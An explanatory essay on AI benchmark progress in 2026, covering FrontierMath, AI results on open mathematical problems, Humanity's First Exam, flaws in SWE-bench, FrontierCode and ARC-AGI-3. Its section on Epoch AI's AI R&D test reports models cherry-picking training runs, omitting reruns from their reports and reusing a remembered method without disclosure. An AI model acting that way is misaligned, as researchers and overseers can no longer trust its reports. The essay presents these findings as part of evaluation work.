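Epoch AI built FrontierMath with over 70 mathematicians, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), a review of mathematical reasoning in language models. They wrote new problems and kept all but 12 private, because a model might have seen a published problem and its solution during training. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote the Tier 4 problems as short research projects. Epoch AI thought some of them might stay "unsolved by AI for decades" (quoted in *AI co-mathematician*, 2026).

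A program marks the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* explains that the model submits a short piece of Python code that produces its answer, often a whole number. The model gets one point if the answer is right and nothing otherwise. It can run its own Python code while it works, and each attempt can use up to a million tokens, about as much text as several long novels.

The same description gives no human baseline, only estimates that a specialist in the relevant branch needs several hours for a typical problem and several days for the hardest ones. The problems cover most of modern mathematics, so a single mathematician would probably fail on most of them in that time, but a team with a specialist for every branch and no deadline might solve nearly all of them.

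OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see many of the problems and solutions, which made its o3 model's score controversial. According to *Thinking Machines*, OpenAI and Epoch AI responded that a verbal agreement prohibited OpenAI from training on them. The scores also provide some evidence against cheating. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five that were held back. That is 25% of the held-back problems and 11% of the rest, the reverse of what cheating would produce, although eight is a small sample. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the leading model in June 2026 was Fable 5, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

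Mistakes in the problems mattered more. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark. A model that solves a problem gets no credit if the answer key is wrong. The corrections raised scores across models but left their ranking broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

### From 2% to 94%

| Date | System | Score | Problems covered |
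|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Best before o3 | 2% | Original set, now Tiers 1–3 |
| December 2024 | o3, as announced | 24% | Original set, now Tiers 1–3 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 24.8% | Tiers 1–3 |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Tier 4 |
| End of 2025 | Best available | 40.7% | Tiers 1–3 |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 48% | Tier 4 |
| September 2026 | Best available | 94% | Probably Tiers 1–3, corrected |
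| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Tier 4, corrected |

People often quote these scores without naming the tier, but you can usually work it out from the percentage. A score of 40.7% is 118 of the 290 private problems that Tiers 1 to 3 had before the corrections, and no whole number of Tier 4's 48 problems gives that percentage. The 94% figure can't be for Tier 4 alone either, because 38 of its 41 remaining private problems would be 93% and 39 would be 95%. The latest Tier 4 score, which ASCII.jp reported when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, works out at 40 out of 41.

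The 24% score for o3 needs more caution. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that no model had reached 25% in Epoch AI's own tests by September 2025, and that o3 was in fifth place. OpenAI announced its score for o3 nine months before GPT-5 got about the same score under Epoch AI's conditions. OpenAI may have tested a different version of o3 or allowed it more computation for each problem.

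### What moved the scores

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers explains most of the progress on FrontierMath. The developer collects many problems with known answers, and the model repeatedly attempts each one, writing out its working. A program checks the final answers against the known ones. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the kind of working that led to right answers more likely, and the cycle repeats with harder problems.

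This works only if some attempts succeed. A model that solves a certain type of problem on one in ten attempts has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, so there is usually a success to reward. If its chance on each attempt is one in 10,000, that figure drops below 0.2% and it learns almost nothing. Larger training runs help because a bigger model trained on more mathematics makes better first guesses. The 25 human demonstrations gave the simulated hand a similar head start in learning to hammer.

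Reinforcement learning also made it worthwhile to let models reason for longer when answering. A model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of its context, so it can use its working as scratch paper to try an approach, notice a contradiction and start again. OpenAI trained o3 to do this. Repeated attempts also help. GPT-5 Pro, for example, solved six Tier 4 problems in each of its two runs, but eight different problems across both.

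Models can also use tools to check their work. With Python, a model can compute the first few hundred cases of a pattern before trying to explain it. With Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a computer can check that every step follows from the ones before. The podcast *An AI Just Solved a 1996 Erdős Problem* (2026) describes a simple way to combine a model with Lean. The model writes a proof, Lean identifies the first step that fails, and the model tries again. A hundred copies do this in parallel until one succeeds. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), Google DeepMind combined language models with Lean to solve nine open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which had been unsolved for 56 years.

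These changes arrived together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. For example, the AI co-mathematician, a system for assisting mathematicians, solved 23 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in a test where Epoch AI typed in the questions and the developers never saw them. But it used its own tools and had no token limit, unlike most systems on the leaderboard, and it probably also ran on newer models than GPT-5 Pro.

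Mathematics suits these methods unusually well. Written mathematics is plentiful, and making and checking attempts takes only computing power. What the model learns in training also carries over completely, because an integral is the same in training as when the model is used.

All four of the usual explanations for the divide predicted early success in mathematics, so that success can't show which of them is right. The timing slightly favours the explanation based on checkable answers over Moravec's paradox. Computers mastered labelling photographs before mathematics, contrary to the paradox, and mathematics improved quickly once developers used checkable answers as rewards.

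### A forecast in log-odds

Someone forecasting the September 2026 score at the end of 2025 could have extended the trend in earlier scores. A straight line through the percentages doesn't work for long, because it soon passes 100%. A common alternative is to convert each score *p* into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and draw the straight line there. On this scale a score of 50% is 0, and each equal step multiplies the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by the same amount. Converted back to percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 100%.

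A score of 2% has log-odds of −3.89, and 40.7% has −0.38, a rise of 3.51 in a year. At the same rate, another 0.7 of a year would add 2.46, bringing the log-odds to 2.08, or a score of about 89%.

If we start instead from o3's 24%, which has log-odds of −1.15, the rise over the year is only 0.77. Adding 70% of that rise to −0.38 gives log-odds of 0.16, or about 54%.

The two starting points are only weeks apart and both lines end at 40.7%, yet the forecasts differ by 35 points. Both were defensible. The line from the lower start includes the sudden jump to o3, so its forecast assumes more jumps will come, while the line from the higher start takes o3 as the baseline. AI Digest's forecasters had split in much the same way, depending on whether they answered before or after o3.

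The actual score was 94%, much closer to the steeper line but still above it. Part of the reason is probably that OpenAI's 24% and Epoch AI's 40.7% came from different test conditions, which made progress in 2025 look slower than it was. Starting instead from GPT-5's 24.8% in September 2025, which Epoch AI measured itself, and counting four months to the end of the year gives a forecast of about 76%. The June corrections also raised the final score by an unknown amount, and no extrapolation could have included them.

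### Results on open problems

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* points out that models can reach a right answer through memory, pattern-matching or shortcuts instead of sound reasoning, and reinforcement learning rewards these methods too whenever they work. Open problems test reasoning better because there is no answer to remember and a solution usually has to include a proof.

At the start of 2026, AI's record on open problems was unimpressive. AI tools had helped settle about 100 of the 1,179 conjectures that Erdős left behind, but Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) reports that ChatGPT at first mainly found existing solutions to similar problems. It had produced an original proof in at least two cases. That February, the mathematician Lauren Williams said in Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026) that AI was not so good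 at creative leaps, or at problems far from any that people had already solved.

That was out of date by May. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) describes how an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among a given number of points on a plane. The model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the same distance occurs more often than mathematicians had believed possible.

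On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of these are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly 6% of them. This is far below the 94% on FrontierMath, whose problems had already been solved by somebody. The model was not run at full effort, though. It used an average of three hours of computing per solution, mostly with a single standard prompt, according to thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*.

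Later that month OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture. Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991 that although waves can focus very sharply at some moment, this never lasts, so they are much less concentrated at a typical moment. The proof covers every dimension and depends on a new auxiliary equation. OpenAI's model found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version was ready the next day, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's statement.

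Local smoothing implies two other famous conjectures, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little space a pencil needs to turn in the air until it has pointed in every direction. A thinner pencil needs less space, but according to the conjecture, only very slightly less. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved this for three dimensions, after mathematicians had tried for five decades (Quanta Magazine, *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture*, 2025). The AI proof settled all the remaining dimensions 19 months later.

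These examples could still be a few lucky successes. To check, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four. The count does not measure AI's success rate on typical open problems, because AI companies have a strong incentive to work on famous ones. But because these problems are famous, many good mathematicians had already tried and failed to solve them.

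One of the 2026 results was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November with the company's Claude models. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) reports that the Lean version of the proof runs to 17 million lines and that the organisations behind Lean and its main library have full confidence in it. In the announcement, reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he steered the work towards the right combination of ideas and that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

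### Recall and search

The objection that models only recall what they have read is fair for many of the early Erdős results, where the solution was already in the literature, but recall can't explain a proof that nobody had written.

A misprint in one of FrontierMath's public problems provided a small test of whether models had memorised the answer. The misprint changed the correct answer, and several models gave 281,718,171,540, the right answer to the misprinted question, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. A model that had memorised the intended answer would have given that instead.

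A weaker version of the objection is true. Models do reuse human methods, as the mathematician Roman Sauer found in October. His favourite trick is to replace a curved space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he says that OpenAI's model used this trick, and two papers based on it, to solve two problems that "could not be farther apart". But he also says that mathematicians themselves have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. Much of their work is seeing that an old trick fits a new problem.

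The other objection is that models just search until something works. This is most plausible for counterexamples, because a single failing case disproves a general claim and a computer can check many cases. If AI were mainly doing this, an unusually large share of its results should be counterexamples. But among the top 300 problems in djbinder's ranking, counterexamples make up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues find almost the same share for AI, 21%, in OpenAI's 372 problems.

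General proofs involve search too, since a model tries many approaches and Lean can reject the bad ones. But even a proof with 100 steps and only two options at each step has about 10^30 possible paths, far too many to search blindly. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the October results took between 1 million and 20 million tokens each. To succeed with so few tokens, a model must be good at guessing which few paths are worth trying.

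## What a near-perfect score leaves unmeasured

When a model works on an open problem in mathematics, it can fail hundreds of times and still succeed, because Lean shows which attempt is right and the failures use only computing time. Most people who use AI have no such check. They ask once and act on the answer, so they need to know a model's dependable performance (what it gets right every time) as well as its best performance (the hardest thing it can do). Dependable performance can be far below best performance, even on questions that most people find easy.

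### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark of dependable performance with 544 questions that need no expertise. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions.

In one question, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the mugs at the front with no steam rising from them (four). In another, it is given a picture of a neon sign and has to list the colour of the third letter of each word (green, yellow, white, blue, blue). Models from several companies got these wrong. Other questions have no picture and involve simple sums with money or rearranging symbols by a fixed rule.

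The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model passes a family only if it answers all the variations correctly on repeated tries.

The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, but on average they passed only 86% of the families. Their pass rates ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with GPT-6.2 Astra the highest. The gap was much larger for weaker models. One model in the main comparison passed just 18.6% of families, although every model in that comparison got at least one right answer in at least 98.5% of them.

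The top five models got at least one right answer in every family, which suggests that they were inconsistent rather than incapable. But this is weak evidence, since a model that can't count mugs will sometimes guess the right number.

### How small error rates add up

If a model has the same chance *p* of being right on every try, and the tries are independent, its chance of being right *k* times in a row is *p*^*k*. At 97% per try, the chance of being right five times in a row is 0.97^5, or about 86%.

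| Chance of being right on each try | 5 in a row | 16 in a row | 100 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 86% | 61% | 5% |
| 99% | 95% | 85% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

An AI agent that takes 100 steps, any of which can ruin the result, needs to be right about 99.99% of the time at each step to finish 99% of its jobs. The same arithmetic applies to household robots. The required accuracy is lower when the agent can notice a mistake and go back.

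The 86% in the table matches the exam result only by coincidence, because the exam did not use five tries. Kelly and colleagues named their measure "family pass^4" for its four tries, and with four questions in a family this apparently means 16 answers per family. The scores show that it can't be only four. If it were, a model that is right on 96% of questions would fail at most about 16% of families, even if every mistake fell in a different one. The lowest-scoring of the top five models failed 19.5%.

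If errors were independent, a model that is right on 97% of single tries would be right 16 times in a row only 61% of the time. The top models did much better than that, so their errors must cluster. This makes sense because a model that misses faint steam in a picture will probably miss it again on the next try, and variations of a question tend to be equally difficult.

Two models can both score 97% on single tries but fail in different ways. One might err at random, with a 3% chance on every question, while the other is always right on 97% of families and always wrong on the rest. If passing a family takes 16 right answers out of 16, the first model passes about 61% of families and the second passes 97%. Real models are somewhere in between, and you can't tell where from their single-try scores. The difference matters in practice because asking several times and taking the most common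 answer fixes most random errors, but not mistakes a model makes every time.

### Choosing questions that models got wrong

Kelly and colleagues collected embarrassing AI mistakes from social media to see what kinds of question caused them, then wrote new questions. In May and June 2026 they gave each new question to five models, four times each, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that anyone could solve it with common sense or perception, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. This left 321 questions, and 136 of these became the basis of the families.

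The exam exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers threw out every question that all five models always got right. There must be a vast number of those, so a model that gets 3% of the exam wrong would presumably get much less than 3% of ordinary easy questions wrong.

The filter is looser than it sounds, though. Suppose a question is not tricky and each model has a 3% chance of getting it wrong each time. The models would still have a 46% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 answers, so the question has a good chance of getting in. One of the five models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is small and cheap, and its mistakes alone could qualify a question. Some questions probably got in by luck or because of a weak model, which helps explain how the best models could score 96% to 98% on a test made of past failures.

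Selection also makes it risky to compare companies. All five models in the filter came from Google, Anthropic or OpenAI, so the exam targets weaknesses of those companies' models. A model from another company might have different weaknesses that the exam doesn't target.

The tasks were meant to be "easy for people" in the sense that a majority of people can complete them. People still make mistakes, and they miscount things too, especially when they have to do it 16 times. A perfect score is reasonable to want from software, but it would be the wrong human baseline.

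### Why pictures are harder

Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. That figure partly reflects how many of the questions have pictures, so it doesn't prove that models are worse at interpreting images than text. Better evidence comes from Kelly and colleagues, who let models reason for longer and found far smaller gains on visual questions than on text and symbols.

A likely explanation is that reasoning can only use information the model has already extracted. A model can spell out a word and count the letters again because the text remains in its context. The picture is also in its context, but as numbers that may not record whether there is steam above the third mug. If that detail is missing, more reasoning won't recover it. A person would look at the picture again more closely. The exam did not let models use tools, so they could not crop and enlarge the picture. A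 harness with those tools might have helped.

The result gives some support to Moravec's paradox, which deep learning's success at labelling photographs had seemed to undermine. Naming the main object in a photo proved much easier than reliably reading small details. But the supply of data could explain this just as well. The internet has billions of captioned pictures, but hardly any of the captions record details such as how many mugs have no steam. The top models still answer most of the visual questions correctly, so their visual performance is weak mainly in comparison with their mathematics.

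### When the test is wrong

A score can also mislead because the benchmark is flawed. SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks in AI Digest's forecasting survey, was the standard measure of AI programming for about 18 months. It has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets a project's code and a description of a bug, and writes a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests, most of which came from the human programmers who originally fixed the bug.

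By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were the cause, OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model often failed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of them had serious faults in the tests or the description. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never gave, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another, the tests covered three bugs but the description mentioned only one.

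That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, barely above the best score at the time. AI Digest's forecasters had expected 88% by the end of 2025. They may have trusted the test too much, though their error had looked like excessive optimism about the models.

A model could still solve a faulty problem if it had been trained on the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required an unmentioned setting called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software. Models from Anthropic and Google had also been trained on some of the problems. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the description and fix for one problem from its ID number alone. Because faulty tests lowered scores and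 leaked answers raised them, nobody could tell what a gain of a few points meant. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too, found that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation, according to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A score of 80.3% therefore means that models passed some of the broken tasks, which is possible partly because some tests accepted incomplete fixes.

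### Would a maintainer accept it?

Even a sound test only checks whether the code works. Maintainers of a software project also care whether the code is readable, fits the rest of the project and leaves unrelated things alone. In June 2026 Cognition, which makes the AI programmer Devin, released a benchmark based on whether a maintainer would accept, or "merge", a change. For *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had more than 20 open-source developers write tasks and marking criteria for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task.

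Some criteria are blocking, meaning a maintainer would refuse a change that failed them. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and one that passes them all gets a weighted mark for quality. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version, released in October, with larger tasks and more attention to thoroughness. For example, if the user reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code nearby, the model should find and fix both.

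The best score at launch was 45.5%, by Claude Opus 5.5. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1, according to Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*. Failures score zero and successes score at most 100%, so at least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's changes must have passed the blocking criteria. The true share is probably higher, and the score should not be read as the percentage of changes that maintainers would accept.

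Human programmers would not all score 100% either. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, and reviewers often found unusual cases that the accepted change had missed. FrontierCode 2.0 may therefore be stricter than maintainers usually are. Cognition also has a commercial interest in showing that AI programming is unsolved, since it sells a product meant to help. Still, the drop in scores from SWE-Bench Pro is large enough to suggest that much code that passes tests would need more work before anyone wanted to keep it.

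### Inventing a training method

Programming benchmarks also give the model its goal, whereas researchers have to come up with an idea themselves, find out whether it works and report the result honestly. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether models could do all of this for AI research (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Two models each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human one, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the human method or had internet access.

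GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Under a more generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35%, but it made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied the useful part from existing work.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by presenting their best scores as typical. Scores vary by chance between training runs, so when a method did nothing, the models repeated almost the same run until they got a good score. If a useless method has an even chance of beating the baseline on each run, it has a 97% chance of doing so at least once in five runs. The models' working shows that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its final report mentioned the reruns only in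 passing, and Sol's left them out, so Epoch AI's staff had to check everything to find out.

The comparison was demanding because the human method was good enough to publish. Most ideas that human researchers try are not, so an average researcher with the same budget might also have failed to match it. One target and two models are also too few to conclude much about AI research in general. But originality was not the only obstacle. Epoch AI later tested newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training, and all of them fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method from memory without disclosing it.

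These failures are surprising given AI's success with open problems in mathematics, since both kinds of work require new ideas. The most likely reason for the difference is the feedback. Lean can check a proof with certainty using little compute, while each training run takes a lot of compute and returns a score that is partly luck.

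## ARC-AGI-3: learning an unfamiliar game while playing it

In Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method, feedback came slowly and every score was partly luck. A simple computer game gives quick, clear feedback, because the same move in the same position always has the same result. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out while playing. The best models scored below 1% at launch. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its earlier reasoning from move to move, and 62.7% when it could keep only its notes.

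### The earlier ARC tests

François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the foundation, published the first ARC test in 2019. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills, not how good it is at any one task. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with one grid in each pair showing the pattern before a change and the other showing it after. The test-taker works out the rule and applies it to a new grid, which takes a person about 30 seconds. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answers to other puzzles doesn't help.

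The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how AI gradually caught up. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models bigger hardly helped. Scores rose sharply only in 2024, when OpenAI's o3 did well by reasoning at length before answering. That year a competition entry also reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model adjusts its weights using a puzzle's examples before trying to solve it.

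A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes each. The best competition entry that year scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the results of 4 December 2026, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%.

The foundation believes that AI companies, deliberately or not, had trained their models on large numbers of similar puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, it gave the model plain grids of numbers and did not mention ARC. The model's reasoning still matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC's own colour code does. Training on thousands of similar puzzles leaves a model less to work out, even if it hasn't memorised the private answers. For the third version, the foundation switched to games and designed the hidden ones to be unlike the public ones.

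### Playing without instructions

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols such as green for "go", so a player can rely only on basic knowledge, for example that objects persist and things fall.

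*ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test: exploring to find out what the controls do, modelling how the game works, setting a goal, and planning how to reach it. Each public game has six to ten levels. The first level is easy enough that random key presses sometimes win it, and later levels combine what players learned in the earlier ones.

In the public game cd82, for instance, the player sees a container and a small picture in the top left corner. One key rotates the container and another pours paint. Nothing explains the picture, but the player may guess that it is a target to copy. The player also has to realise that the container's angle decides where the paint goes. Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 finished all six levels. The other three completed two at most, which suggests that the hard part is understanding the game.

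Claude Opus 4.7 failed at this in the spring of 2026. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, by its fourth move it had identified the key that rotated the container, and by its sixth the key that poured paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan. The ARC Prize Foundation found this mistake often in 160 playthroughs by Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 took a game about key combinations for Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that a model sometimes won a level without understanding why, and so had nothing useful to take into the next one.

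Models may have struggled partly because they had trouble reading the screen. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games with short strings of text in place of grids, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which officially scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, beat every level of all five. The comparison is loose, because some of the original puzzles depend on spatial logic that text can't reproduce, and the public games are easier than the hidden ones used for official scores. Still, the result fits with Humanity's First Exam, where models had much more trouble with pictures than with text.

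### How the score compares models with people

The score measures how many actions a model needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, its score is (*h*/*a*)². A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%, at which point the foundation stops the attempt. Because the ratio is squared, blind trial and error earns very little. A model that beats the baseline can score up to 115% on a level, which can offset a slightly slow level elsewhere in the game.

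Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a six-level game, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21, so the last level is worth 29% of the game. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a model that completes only the first three levels scores at most 6/21, or 29%, however well it plays them. The final score is the average over all games.

Models that play very differently can get the same average score. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score 63%, and so would one that matched people on 63% of the games and scored zero on the rest.

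To set the baseline, the foundation recruited members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that 486 participants tried 414 candidate games between them. Nobody told them how to play. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. The foundation originally used the second-best player's count, but changed this in April because a single lucky run could set the standard.

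People who gave up don't affect the baseline, so it describes a typical successful player rather than a typical person. The foundation often states that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people beat each one. According to the replay counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%) on the public games. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would have scored 48%.

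Some of those failures were probably due more to a lack of patience than a lack of ability. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, and a participant who was stuck had little reason to keep trying for $5. Even so, a score of 100% is well above what an ordinary person achieves on a first try.

### From below 1% to 100% in nine months

The foundation tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, which it does not publish but has to send to the companies' servers. The table gives the main scores. The one official harness before September seems to have worked much like the later "standard" one.

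| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | Below 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The results of 4 December also covered a competition for open-source systems that run without an internet connection, played on another 55 games that the foundation guards more closely. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal. Nobody has claimed the $700,000 grand prize, which requires 100%. ARC Prize reports that the same team had won a smaller prize in June with a small open language model that played by writing and running Python code.

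### What each harness lets a model remember

In each request, the harness sends the model the current state of the game, and the model reasons privately, then replies with an action. The harness determines how much of this information is still available to the model when it chooses its next move.

Under the standard harness, the model carries forward notes that it selects. The foundation originally instructed models, "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn," so anything in the reply could serve as a note, but the model's private reasoning was not carried forward. The provider adapter uses the AI company's own software to preserve that reasoning between requests. It also uses compaction, which replaces the history with a summary when the history gets too long, so the game can continue.

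The adapter passes reasoning from one move to the next within a single playthrough. Some press reports incorrectly described it as carrying knowledge between separate attempts at a game. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that a player can restart the current level, which counts as an action, but cannot return to an earlier level or to the start of the game.

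GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that the model had to work out the game again on every move. It could see a list of its past moves with brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. The list was also incomplete because the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell only about 42 screens would fit.

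OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, two settings it already used in its own products. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 was tested on the semi-private games, which are harder, so the comparison doesn't show that Sol was better.

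Astra's results suggest that more reasoning can partly make up for a poor memory. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium up, which left little room for improvement. Among these settings, the maximum also cost the least with either harness, because Astra needed fewer moves.

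Better memory can't explain all of the progress. With both settings on, Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra nearly completed the harder ones. In an earlier experiment, researchers at Duke University gave Claude Opus 4.6 a harness that let it search its own history with Python code. This raised its score on a version of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another public game it scored 0% with or without the code.

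### Which score to count

People normally remember what they were thinking a moment ago when they play a game, and the human testers could all do this. The adapter score therefore seems the better measure of whether AI can learn an unfamiliar game. It also better reflects how people use these models, since OpenAI applies the same settings in ChatGPT.

Chollet largely accepts this argument. According to The Decoder, he objects to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them. He acknowledged that letting each company use its own settings creates a "potential parity issue", which he can accept as long as the settings and costs are clearly reported.

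The standard score is useful for comparing companies because every model gets the same treatment. It also measures how well a model writes down what it will need later, which is useful in its own right. By that measure, Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in December, even though Astra got a perfect score with the adapter.

Neither score would establish artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the foundation's definition, which is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize (2025) said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Beating one set of games removes only one group of such tasks, and the technical report called the remaining gap "definitionally a moving target". The foundation took this position before any model had done well on the games, so it was not a response to high scores.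 Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

The result still matters. In the spring, when top scores were below 1%, Chollet said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

### How Astra plays

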